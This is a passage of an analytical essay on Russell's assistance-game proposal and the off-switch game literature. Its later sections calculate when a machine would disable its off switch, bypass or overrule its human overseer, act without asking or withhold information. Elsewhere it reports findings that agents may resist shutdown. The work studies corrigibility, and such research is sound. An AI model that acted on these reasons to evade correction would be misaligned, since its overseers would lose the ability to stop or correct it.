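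The second principle separates his proposal from a search for the perfect objective. A machine that is certain of its objective would ignore people shouting that it is about to destroy the world, because nothing they do can change what it is trying to achieve. An uncertain machine would treat the shouting as evidence about what people want, and Russell argues that it would even have a reason to let them switch it off. He expects its predictions about what people want to remain highly uncertain and incomplete. He therefore accepts part of the critics' conclusion from the start, since the machine serves a person's complete preferences without ever having a complete list of them.

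AI researchers had been building uncertainty about the world into their systems since the 1980s, but they almost always assumed that the objective was known. In a note, Russell considers a technical excuse for this assumption. Mathematically, being unsure what one likes is the same as being sure that one likes "likable" things but unsure which things those are, so ordinary methods for handling uncertainty about the world should be enough. He calls this a trick that appears to turn a fact about a person into a fact about objects. It does not show that a machine should look to the person to find out which things are likable.

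The third principle is meant to let the machine become more useful as it learns and to tie the word "preferences" to something observable. A machine needs that link because preferences are inside people. Russell argues (p. 177) that if a preference had no effect on any choice a person made, or would make in any circumstances, it would probably be meaningless to say that she had it.

This argument supports less than the machine needs, because it excludes only preferences that never affect any choice. Two different sets of preferences can still produce the same choices through different planners, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for the way choices depend on preferences. The cake lover and the weak-willed dieter both have preferences that affect what they do, and both eat cake every evening. Russell assumes only that choices depend on preferences in some "possibly very complicated" way, and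 the third principle does not specify the planner.

Russell is optimistic partly because machines would have so much evidence of human preferences to learn from. They could learn from what people do in front of cameras and keyboards, and from books, films and broadcasts. Even Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper traded for barley reveal something about what people wanted. The way people have arranged the world is evidence too. An alien who visited while everyone was on holiday could infer from vases standing in the middle of tables that people don't want them to fall. A machine would have to interpret all this carefully, since some of it is propaganda and fiction.

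More evidence can answer some questions about a person's preferences. Russell describes an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A machine observing him should learn that he wants his children to do well, and it can help him in ways that harm nobody. If he were simply greedy, he would probably spend the money differently, and further observation could reveal this. But more evidence does not resolve the critics' ambiguities, which remain even given a person's complete policy.

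### Rankings of whole lives

Russell explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment on page 26, which he repeats beside the three principles. Harriet watches two movies, each showing a future life she might lead, in enough detail that watching it is like living it. She then says which life she prefers, or that she doesn't mind. Her preferences are the rankings she would give in this way. They cover anything she might care about, including what happens to other people, so someone who wants only to reduce the suffering of others has preferences in the same sense as someone who wants to be rich.

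Russell treats everyday choices as indirect evidence of this ranking, not as part of what defines it. On page 236, Alice is about to leave high school, and a career counselor offers her a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner." She is reasonably unsure, because she doesn't know whether she would mind coal dust more than book dust, how she would make the best of each career, or how long the local mine will stay open. Her answer would be only indirect evidence of which life she prefers, because the job titles describe almost nothing about the lives that would follow.

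People can also be wrong about their own preferences. Some people find the durian, a strong-smelling fruit, delicious and others compare it to sewage. Russell had deliberately never tried one and did not know which group he belonged to, but he held that the question had an answer. Similarly, he thinks that even if Harriet cannot say in advance which of two lives she would prefer, there is an answer, "based on who you are now." A robot might know part of that answer before she does, for example by detecting her genetic tendency to hate durian.

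Turning a ranking into a reward function requires numbers, which Russell gets from gambles. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions, her choices maximize the expected value of some numerical utility. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Another is that, between two lotteries with the same two prizes, she prefers the one with the better chance of the prize she likes more. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars they would accept in place of a guaranteed ten million. They said about 50%. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a billion dollars was worth only about twice as much to them as ten million.

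The same method could put numbers on lives. In a note about comparing different people's utilities, Russell mentions a scale on which immediate death counts as 0 and a maximally happy life as 1. If Harriet is indifferent between a particular life and a gamble with a 70% chance of the happiest life and a 30% chance of immediate death, that life is worth 0.7 to her. A machine needs numbers like this whenever its actions carry risks, because a ranking alone doesn't show how large a risk of a bad life Harriet would accept for the chance of a better one.

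Russell defines preferences as rankings of whole lives, which covers more than the reward function in the formal game. The game values a course of events by adding up the rewards from each step, possibly discounting later ones. Russell points out on page 240 that researchers adopted such sums for mathematical convenience and that preferences need not fit them. Suppose Harriet can have five periods with a happiness of 10 in each, or five periods with a happiness of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The first has the larger total, 50 against 40, but she may prefer the second. If she judges a life by its best period, no way of assigning rewards to separate periods will reproduce her ranking, because the value of a good period depends on whether she has already had a better one. The game can represent her preferences only if its states record what has happened to her so far.

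None of this assumes that Harriet behaves rationally. Russell notes that people cannot even find the right moves in chess, and planning their own futures is much harder. He attributes their mistakes to the difficulty of the problem, not to their preferences. He thinks it would be unreasonable to base a theory of beneficial AI on the assumption that humans are rational, but "quite reasonable" to suppose that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over future lives. A robot cannot satisfy Harriet's inconsistent preferences, such as preferring pizza A to B, B to C, and C to A, but it can still satisfy her consistent ones, such as preferring any pizza to none.

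Russell gives two further reasons for accepting the assumption. First, a machine needs much less than a full preference ranking to avoid catastrophe. It is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it to them in detail. Second, he lists roughly coherent and stable preferences among the assumptions that have to be true or "we might as well go home," because without them "beneficial" would have no meaning (p. 189).

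The second is a reason to act as though people have such preferences, but it isn't evidence that they do. The first is convincing but supports only a modest goal, and Russell hopes for much more. On page 187 he sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to prove, in which a machine's behavior is very likely to be very close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could do. Whether a machine meets that standard depends on how people rank good lives that differ only slightly, and people who agree that extinction is bad may have no clear ranking of such lives.

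The two-movies definition supplies a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann said observation could not provide. In their terms, Russell stipulates the planner for one situation by assuming that someone who has seen both lives in full reports her preference without error. If we accept this, Harriet's complete policy determines what she wants, because it includes what she would say after watching a life with nightly cake and a life without it. If she would choose the life without cake, she is by definition a dieter, however many slices she eats. This is more plausible than assuming that people choose rationally when deciding whether to eat cake.

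Critics can still challenge Russell's thought experiment, in which a person compares movies of possible lives. Like the proposal that Shah answered in 2018, it contains a model of mistakes, in this case that people make none when judging the movies. Yet Russell also reports the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge a remembered experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Someone who had just watched an entire life would have to judge it from memory. She might rank a long, contented life that ended badly below a short one that ended well, and we could reasonably ask whether that was her preference or a mistake.

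Russell acknowledges that nobody can run the test, so the definition specifies what would count as the right answer but not how to find it. The machine has to predict what Harriet would say about the movies from her everyday behavior, which requires a model of how her preferences produce that behavior.

### Working back from mistakes

Russell takes up human error on pages 232 to 235. He estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices about moving muscles in a lifetime. He then imagines the fastest computer that the laws of physics allow, a billion trillion trillion times faster than any that existed at the time, spending a year listing every possible sequence of English words. It would get as far as sequences of eleven words. No one could compare all the lives open to them, so people often act against their own preferences.

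Human Compatible uses the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee made one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could have detected this. A machine that assumed he was rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. A machine must know something about how he thinks to reach the sensible conclusion that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough.

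Russell concludes that AI researchers, cognitive scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists have a serious research problem. They need to understand human cognition well enough for machines to "reverse-engineer" behavior and recover the preferences behind it, to the extent that these exist. In a note he explains that he wants a software-level model of how preferences generate behavior, not a detailed account of neurons. This is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, fitted to actual people.

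Russell writes that people can already infer some of each other's preferences because they can use their own brains to simulate other people's thinking. A child can reason that if she wanted X she would do what her mother is doing, so her mother must want X. A reader of the 2018 series had offered the same explanation. Machines don't have human brains and are unlikely to get a complete model of one soon, so Russell suggests starting with the main ways people depart from rationality.

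In *Human Compatible*, Russell recognizes that preferences are hard to infer from behavior, partly because people act within a hierarchy of commitments. While typing a sentence, he can choose how to finish it, but it never occurs to him to stop and take an online rap course or burn down the house for the insurance. Some of the options he doesn't consider might be better than what he is doing. To interpret his behavior, a machine would need to know what activity he was engaged in, what he was trying to achieve within it, and how that related to his longer-term preferences. Russell thinks even partial answers would be useful.

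Emotion can also make people act against their preferences. Harriet slaps her ten-year-old daughter Alice in anger and frustration, and may regret it immediately. Robbie should usually put this down to anger and a lack of self-control, and not conclude that Harriet enjoys hurting children. But Robbie can also learn from her anger. If Harriet is angry because Alice won't do her homework, that is evidence of how much she wants Alice to have a better chance in life than she had. Russell thinks rudimentary models of emotion could prevent the worst errors.

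Russell does not discuss Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem here. The notes to chapters 6 through 10 don't cite their paper, though they mention Armstrong for other work, including an article on how to use an AI that only answers questions and a news story about his warning that robots might keep people in coffins on heroin drips.

On page 244, Russell comes closest to the critics' first theorem when he discusses nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that lead people to choose "better," for example by saving more for retirement. If the new behavior continues after the nudge is gone, he writes, something in the person has changed. It could be her cognitive architecture, which he describes as turning underlying preferences into behavior, or the preferences themselves. He thinks it is probably a bit of both. He offers no way to tell how much each changed, and according to that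 theorem, nobody could work it out from behavior alone.

Russell writes that love and gratitude partly constitute our preferences, so actions they guide can be rational, whereas Harriet's anger led her to do something she didn't want. A finished science of the mind could describe in detail how anger and love arise, how long they last and what they make people do. But a machine could not learn from that description which emotion belongs to the planner and which to the reward function. Armstrong's machine with two buttons raised the same difficulty, even though everyone could read its program. Russell relies on the regret that follows the slap. Regret may be a good test, but using it assumes that Harriet knows what she wants when she is calm and not when she is angry.

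Russell makes a similar judgment about cake. On page 243, Harriet says she would like to change her preferences so that she wants cake less than she does now. Russell replies that she already prefers a future with less cake, and that she really wants a change in her cognitive architecture so that her behavior reflects this better. He is treating her as a weak-willed dieter. Most people would understand her that way, and it fits the two-movies definition, which gives more weight to her view of a whole future than to what she does on a given evening. But his conclusion depends on that definition, because someone who loves cake and wants to sound disciplined could say the same thing.

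Russell therefore mostly moves the missing assumption rather than supplying it. He puts part of it in the definition of preferences and the rest in judgments about anger, haste and habit, which he expects science to inform. This still helps with small choices, such as whether to eat durian, because people can try both options. Scientists can then compare what a person chose beforehand with what she says after trying both, and learn which habits and feelings lead her astray. They cannot do this for careers or the long-term future of a country, so a machine would have to assume that the same corrections apply there.

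Russell also mentions formal guarantees that a machine using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can learn enough about a person's preferences to perform as well as that person. Shah had already distinguished matching a person's performance from surpassing it, and the critics' argument concerns machines that surpass it.

A further difficulty in the book needs no irrationality at all. Russell considers having machines give little or no weight to envy and pride, as they might with sadism. A formula on page 319 shows how these feelings enter Alice's utility, where *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ are her well-being and Bob's, *C* is how much she cares about him, *E* is her envy and *P* her pride:

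*U*ᴬ = *w*ᴬ + *C*·*w*ᴮ − *E*·(*w*ᴮ − *w*ᴬ) + *P*·(*w*ᴬ − *w*ᴮ)

Collecting terms gives (1 + *E* + *P*)·*w*ᴬ + (*C* − *E* − *P*)·*w*ᴮ. Suppose Alice has a caring coefficient of *C* = 0.5, an envy coefficient of *E* = 0.25 and no pride. Her utility is 1.25*w*ᴬ + 0.25*w*ᴮ. A second Alice with *C* = 0.2 and no envy or pride has utility *w*ᴬ + 0.2*w*ᴮ. The first Alice's utility is 1.25 times the second's, so both make the same choice in every situation. For example, both would refuse to give up 3 units of their own well-being so that Bob could gain 10.

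If Robbie ignores envy, it should count −3 + 0.5 × 10 = +2 for the first Alice and go ahead, and −3 + 0.2 × 10 = −1 for the second and hold back. Russell acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish an Alice who cares a lot and is envious from one who cares only a little. Under his own formula, the machine cannot distinguish them if it has only her choices between amounts of well-being for herself and Bob. A machine meant to satisfy only some of a person's preferences therefore has to know more about her than how she ranks the outcomes.

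### Disagreement at Russell's own center

Russell heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Shah was a student there when he compiled the 2018 series. They agreed that a machine should not maximize an objective it is certain of, but Shah doubted that a person's complete preferences were the right target. Russell's remarks about vases on tables nevertheless cite a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the state in which people have left the world. Hadfield-Menell's podcast interview showed that he regarded the 2016 game as the simplest member of a larger family, which could include games where the machine has to learn much less than a person's whole ranking of lives.

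Alex Turner, a researcher who had spent two summers at the center, reviewed the book soon after it appeared. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* praises its explanation of why a fixed objective is dangerous but questions the remedy. Turner stresses that the book is for general readers and that Russell may have answers he left out. He also thinks it would be silly to reject a research plan because it has unsolved problems, but he objects that Russell's plan needs one component after another to be "right enough." The machine needs a good model of human mistakes and must work out what people believe while it is still learning what they want. If it considers the right possibilities and learns the person's policy completely, it may also stop accepting correction.

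For illustration, if there were five such components, each with an independent 90% chance of being good enough, all five would be good enough only 59% of the time. The main question is how much damage one failure would do. Russell writes as if rough models would give rough but useful help, while Turner fears that a machine optimizing hard for slightly wrong preferences could have terrible results.

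Turner illustrates this with a component that Russell does not discuss as a problem: finding the human. A machine that serves Harriet's preferences has to pick her out in its own model of the world. Its designers have to specify what "Harriet" refers to before the machine has built that model, and the model may not divide the world into people as we do. If they fix the model in advance so they can point to her in it, the machine may have reasons to change it to predict better. If the machine points to something that is almost but not quite Harriet, it will infer the preferences of something that isn't a person. Turner suspects that small errors here would matter a great deal, and he doubts that the problem has a clean solution.

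For comparison, Turner describes Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents. An agent, Arthur, estimates how a man, Hugh, would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur does not try to bring about any state of the world. If its predictions are somewhat wrong, Turner expects it to perform worse but almost certainly not to work against Hugh, because a policy that follows a predictor's advice step by step does not have the same reasons to gain resources or avoid correction.

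One reader of the review said it was not obvious that Christiano's approach was much more robust, because Arthur also has to learn what "thought about it at length" means and needs a model of the current Hugh as a starting point. Turner answered that developers could use examples to train a system to reproduce people's considered ratings, without the system having to locate the person in a model of the world. A second reader worried that if Hugh would disapprove of an agent that held accurate beliefs on some subject, Arthur would have a reason not to hold them, or to act as if it didn't.

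The first of these exchanges settles less than it may seem to, because "at length" contains a hidden normative assumption like the one in Russell's movies. Both designs depend on what a person would say under ideal conditions that nobody can arrange. But Hugh rates one action at a time, while Russell's machine acts on a ranking of entire futures, including futures very unlike anything it has evidence about.

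The reader who had questioned Arthur's robustness also wondered why Russell had not described his agenda in more technical detail or engaged more with technical AI safety researchers, when even graduate students at his center apparently knew little about his approach. Someone answered that he had spent a long time talking to academics and policymakers and writing the book. The center's students worked on particular models and algorithms, which Russell tied to the complete preferences of everyone on Earth.

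### Whose preferences, after the book

Russell later defended the same target against a different complaint. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, had written that people share no single conception of the good life, so aligning AI must mean recognizing many belief systems. Gardels published Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine, and he referred Gardels to the passage in his book about learning a separate model for each person. Each model would still predict which life that person would prefer, and Russell still expected the predictions to be uncertain and incomplete.

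Russell added that a simple machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect the differences between people. An action that affected only Chinese people would reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and one that affected only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism. If an action affected both groups and they disagreed, somebody would have to make a trade-off, whether an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God. This is a good answer to Gardels's question about which values a machine should follow, but it does not address the objections of 2018, which concern a single person whose behavior the machine already knows completely.

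Russell did set a limit in his exchange with Gardels. If someone has a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you, he said, most people would say that your right to life comes first every time, and this puts an upper bound on how much weight such beliefs can have. A plain sum of utilities has no such bound, so it would protect you only if your wish to live, together with the wishes of those who care about you, outweighed the wishes of the believers, however many there were. Russell bases the bound on what most people would say about rights, so it is a judgment about which preferences should prevail. Under the third principle, a machine could learn that people make this judgment, but the first principle, as he wrote it, does not give the judgment priority over the sum.

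## Why would a machine unsure of our preferences let us switch it off?

Russell wants machines to serve preferences that they will never fully know, so he needs them to be safe while they are still largely ignorant. His test is whether people can switch a machine off. If they can, he argues, they may be able to control it in other ways too, and if they can't, they are in real trouble. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't finish the job once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to add shutdown to a machine's existing objective, but at best they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley group wanted a machine with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

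### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced an assistance game to one decision for each player. Suppose Robbie has a plan to repaint Harriet's kitchen while she is at work. The plan has a value *u* to her, which she knows and Robbie does not. Robbie moves first and has three options:

- carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth *u*;
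- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her the plan and wait, after which she either lets Robbie go ahead (*u*) or switches it off (0).

Disabling the off switch is one way of taking the first option, and simply not asking is another.

If Harriet is rational, she lets Robbie go ahead when *u* is zero or more and switches it off when *u* is negative. Waiting therefore produces the larger of *u* and 0, and its expected value to Robbie is E[max(*u*, 0)]. Without waiting, the best Robbie can do is max(E[*u*], 0), by acting if the plan looks good on average and switching itself off if it doesn't. Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0, its average is never less than E[*u*] or 0, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

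Suppose Robbie believes there is an 80% chance that Harriet will like the newly painted kitchen, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that she will hate it, which would be worth −20. Painting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for her approval is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she will veto the plan if she would hate the result. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that her veto prevents. Robbie thinks the plan is probably good but still does better by letting her stop it.

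In most planning problems, uncertainty about the reward function makes no difference to what a machine should do. If the machine can't learn more about the reward from what it sees, it can replace all the possibilities with their average and behave the same way. A Robbie that did this would treat the kitchen as worth 4 for certain and would have no reason to ask. But Harriet's decision depends on *u*, so Robbie can learn something from it that the average leaves out. Waiting would be useless if her decision had nothing to do with *u*. If she tossed a coin, for example, waiting would be worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the decision theory theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

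### What Robbie no longer needs to know

The game predates the objections of 2018, but it bears on them, and Russell's book made it a central part of the case for inferring complete preferences. The critics argued that a machine could never identify a person's reward function. In this game Robbie doesn't need to identify Harriet's. It needs only her verdict on one plan, and it has a reason to ask because it doesn't know her preferences. Rohin Shah, summarizing the book for his newsletter, wrote that a model of how preferences lead to behavior is extremely hard to get completely right, but that if uncertainty makes a machine accept shutdown, people might be able to correct the model's mistakes as they come up. It was not obvious to him that this would be enough.

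The argument does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem altogether. Robbie can treat Harriet's pressing the off switch as evidence that she would dislike the kitchen only if it assumes something about her planner. If she always chose the worse option, she would veto a kitchen she would love and allow one she would hate, and waiting would be worth −4. Her behavior alone could never rule this out. But Robbie needs to assume only that she can usually tell whether she would like a plan when someone shows it to her, which is a much smaller assumption than a full theory of her mistakes.

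### How many mistakes are too many

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. She then allows a good plan with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*. Painting without asking is still worth 4, so Robbie stops waiting when *e* is above one third.

The same calculation works for any plan that looks good on average. Let *G* be the expected benefit, which is the chance that the plan is good times its average value when it is good, and let *L* be the expected harm, calculated the same way. Acting is worth *G* − *L*, and waiting is worth *G* − *e*(*G* + *L*). Waiting is therefore better as long as *e* is below *L* / (*G* + *L*), which is 4/12 in the kitchen example. If Robbie were certain the plan was good, *L* would be zero and it would not wait for anybody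 who ever made a mistake.

Above the threshold, Harriet's veto no longer changes what Robbie thinks is best. If she errs 40% of the time and says no, there is still a 73% chance that she would like the kitchen, and painting it is worth 1.8 on average. If Robbie reconsidered after her refusal, it would paint the kitchen anyway.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities and lets the machine hold any belief about *u*. It models an unreliable person as a random draw between a rational person and one with exactly opposite preferences. Robbie's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the chance that Harriet decides correctly in each case. The table applies the paper's formula to the kitchen.

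| Harriet | Stops a good plan | Allows a bad plan | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Errs evenly | 20% | 20% | 5.6 |
| Approves nearly everything | 0% | 90% | 4.4 |
| Turns down most things | 60% | 0% | 3.2 |

Robbie would consult the Harriet who approves nearly everything, since catching one bad plan in ten is better than catching none. It would bypass the Harriet who rejects most plans, even though she never approves a bad one, because it believes that most of its plans are good and counts every good plan she blocks as a loss. A safety engineer would probably prefer the stricter Harriet as an overseer.

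The formula is exact only if Harriet's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose that a good kitchen is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, which still averages 10, and that her only mistake is to turn down the ones worth 1. Under the formula, waiting is worth 4, the same as painting without asking. Its true value is 0.4 × 19 = 7.6. Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of errors, but it undervalues waiting for a person who gets the important decisions right.

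Boltzmann-rational people err in this way, making mistakes less often as the stakes grow. In the original kitchen example, with λ at 0.1, Harriet would stop a good plan 27% of the time but allow the bad one, where more is at stake, only 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4. With λ at 0.05, it would be worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed this kind of person for the case in which Robbie's belief about *u* is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*, where *s* measures how sharply Harriet's willingness to let the plan go ahead rises with its value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules what Robbie would have done. The second term is what Robbie would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is the better choice when Robbie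 is very uncertain and her decisions closely follow the plan's value.

Their own example shows that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone, there is little doubt about what the toddler needs from the car, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. This is sensible, but it leaves the car to decide whether its passenger is competent, and the same inequality would lead it to ignore an adult whose judgment it underrated.

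### A shared payoff, one round and free advice

The theorem also requires that Robbie's payoff be *u* alone. Suppose Robbie also gets a private bonus *b* whenever a kitchen is painted. Acting is now worth 4 + *b* to Robbie, and waiting is worth 8 + 0.8*b*, because a rational Harriet still blocks the plan 20% of the time. Robbie bypasses her if *b* is more than 20, which is the size of the harm her veto would prevent. The extreme case is a machine with a fixed objective, such as one rewarded only for painting. *The shutdown problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) contains three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something else to do so. Without the shared payoff, there is no general reason to expect a capable machine to leave its switch alone.

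The game also ends after one plan, and Harriet can refuse only by switching Robbie off. In real life, she might want Robbie to forget the kitchen and cook dinner instead. Suppose dinner is worth 5. If Robbie leaves its switch alone and waits, it paints and cooks 80% of the time and is off the rest of the time, for an expected value of 0.8 × 15 = 12. If it disables the switch but still obeys her about the kitchen, it always cooks, for a total of 8 + 5 = 13.

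Shah raised a similar objection. A machine that is fairly confident that doing nothing is harmless could disable the switch, do nothing, and watch Harriet until it understood why she wanted to turn it off. He did not think this was obviously bad, since a machine that did nothing until it knew how to help would not be a catastrophe. He expected really bad outcomes only if the machine became confident of the wrong reward function. But by then Harriet would have lost her off switch and could rely only on the machine's good behavior. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, Harriet's decision is the only source of information about *u*. They concede that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

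The argument also requires that asking cause Harriet no inconvenience. If interrupting her at work takes *c* away from her, waiting is worth 8 − *c*, and Robbie stops asking when *c* is above 4. When he is surer of the plan, a smaller inconvenience is enough to stop him. With a 99% chance that she would like the kitchen, her veto is worth only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and any greater inconvenience outweighs it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on free feedback. Going ahead without asking is harmless for kitchens, and most people couldn't bear an assistant that asked about everything. For larger decisions, it matters how likely the machine thinks a disaster is. If the 1% chance were of losing 10,000 units instead of 20, Harriet's veto would be worth 100, and Robbie would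 ask unless the inconvenience to her was greater than that.

### When the machine knows things that Harriet doesn't

In the original game, Harriet knows everything relevant that Robbie knows, as well as her own preferences. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, point out that people worry most about being able to shut down machines that know far more than they do. They kept the shared payoff, the perfectly rational human and Robbie's option to ask her without penalty, but let each player see only part of the situation.

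In their main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only Robbie knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
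|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If Robbie always waits, Harriet has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if Robbie runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Harriet still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so under the best policies Robbie sometimes acts without permission, even though Harriet is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing.

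Garber and colleagues prove that if Harriet's information makes Robbie's redundant, there is a best pair of policies in which Robbie always waits. If Robbie's information makes hers redundant, there is a best pair in which it never waits. Robbie may wait less when Harriet knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), when Harriet sees only the first digit, Robbie's best policy is always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, always waiting would average 7/6, but Robbie's best policy is to run one of its two types of code without asking, which averages 4/3. Because Robbie now asks about only one type, Harriet can infer from its question which code it has and refuse exactly the combination that would lose them 5. They also found games in which Robbie waits less after losing information of its own.

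If Robbie can tell Harriet everything it has seen, there is again a best pair of policies in which it always waits. In the file example, this would raise the average payoff to 2, because she would refuse exactly the two bad combinations. Limited communication may make things worse. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes Robbie from always waiting to almost never waiting. They also consider a Harriet who infers nothing from Robbie's asking, which is probably closer to how people behave. Giving this Harriet more information can lower the payoff, so Robbie may have a reason to withhold it.

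These results are less alarming than they sound. The model treats running a script without asking and disabling an off switch as the same move, and the examples are tiny games built to make a point. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Harriet is also better off in every example, but they say there is still reason to object because the game's payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. The Berkeley program, however, intends the shared payoff to be her whole reward function. If it is, and it includes any wish she has to be consulted, she loses nothing on average when Robbie acts alone. If it isn't, she needs the switch for the cases the payoff leaves out, and the theorem gives Robbie no reason to respect it there.

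### Off-switching not guaranteed

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, disputes the comparison with free information. That comparison relies on a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, which assumes that the decision maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition.

Designers might prefer machines that give special weight to the worst case, as many people do. Such an agent sometimes avoids free information because it gives extra weight to the risk that evidence will mislead it. Agents that don't assign precise probabilities to things they know little about can do the same. Neth also points out that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. A sufficiently advanced machine would realize that its updating might fail,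 and any nonzero probability of failure creates some situation in which it maximizes expected utility by refusing to learn. This proves that such situations exist but not that they are common, and designers could avoid building agents that put extra weight on the worst case. Neth accepts that avoiding them is reasonable but thinks it would be a significant drawback if machines could not share people's attitudes to risk.

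His other objection, which doesn't depend on unusual agents, starts from Russell's example of a machine deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. The machine considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so that the machine is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Then he supposes that her answer is misleading with a small probability ε, because she is lying or deceiving herself or because the machine mishears her. Asking is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the machine books without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

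This is the threshold *L* / (*G* + *L*) again, where the expected harm *L* is only 0.5 and the expected benefit *G* is 40.5. In Russell's version of the example, the machine would still ask if up to 31% of answers were misleading. Neth adds that for any nonzero rate ε of misleading answers, however small, some machine would be confident enough to skip the question.

Neth also uses the example to separate deferring from learning. Suppose ε is 2% and the machine can hear Alice's answer but doesn't have to follow it. Listening carries no penalty, so by Good's theorem the machine is willing to listen. But if she says no, booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so the machine books anyway. He calls a guarantee that machines will listen in this sense "cold comfort."

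A defender can reply that a machine with reasonable beliefs is right to overrule an answer that is probably a mistake. Neth agrees, but he presumes that reasonable beliefs are hard to specify. People turned to the off-switch game because they could not write down the correct reward function, and he presumes that the correct prior over reward functions is just as hard to write. He imagines a machine that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange forever. If the machine also suspects that people might send it misleading signals, it may go ahead without asking.

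The designer's problem seems easier than it was before, because a prior that gives enough weight to serious harm is less demanding than a correct list of everything people value. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine more uncertain than its evidence justified produced less value for the person, and that the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

Neth argues that failures to defer matter even if they are rare, because a single one could be irreversible. He adds that people mislead others about their preferences so often that there is no good reason to expect the failures to be rare. He ends with a dilemma for Russell's hope of provably beneficial machines. With strong assumptions, we can prove interesting theorems, but only about machines that may never exist. Weaker assumptions apply to real machines but let us prove very little. He still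 accepts the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along, instead of giving them a fixed reward function.

Hadfield-Menell had made a weaker claim for the theory than the one Neth criticizes. He told AXRP that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. He said that building today's systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce the most extreme risks, because current inference methods cannot keep track of the uncertainty that a dangerous system would need to have. He thought the theory was useful for showing researchers where to work, and he pointed to the problem of estimating uncertainty about what people value.

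## What happens to that deference when the machine is confident or wrong?

In the kitchen example, Robbie was initially 80% sure that Harriet would like its plan. Suppose it learns more about her taste until it is 99% sure. Painting without asking is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting for a Harriet who makes the wrong decision with probability *e* is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so Robbie stops waiting when *e* is above about 2%. At 80%, it would have stopped waiting only when *e* was above one third.

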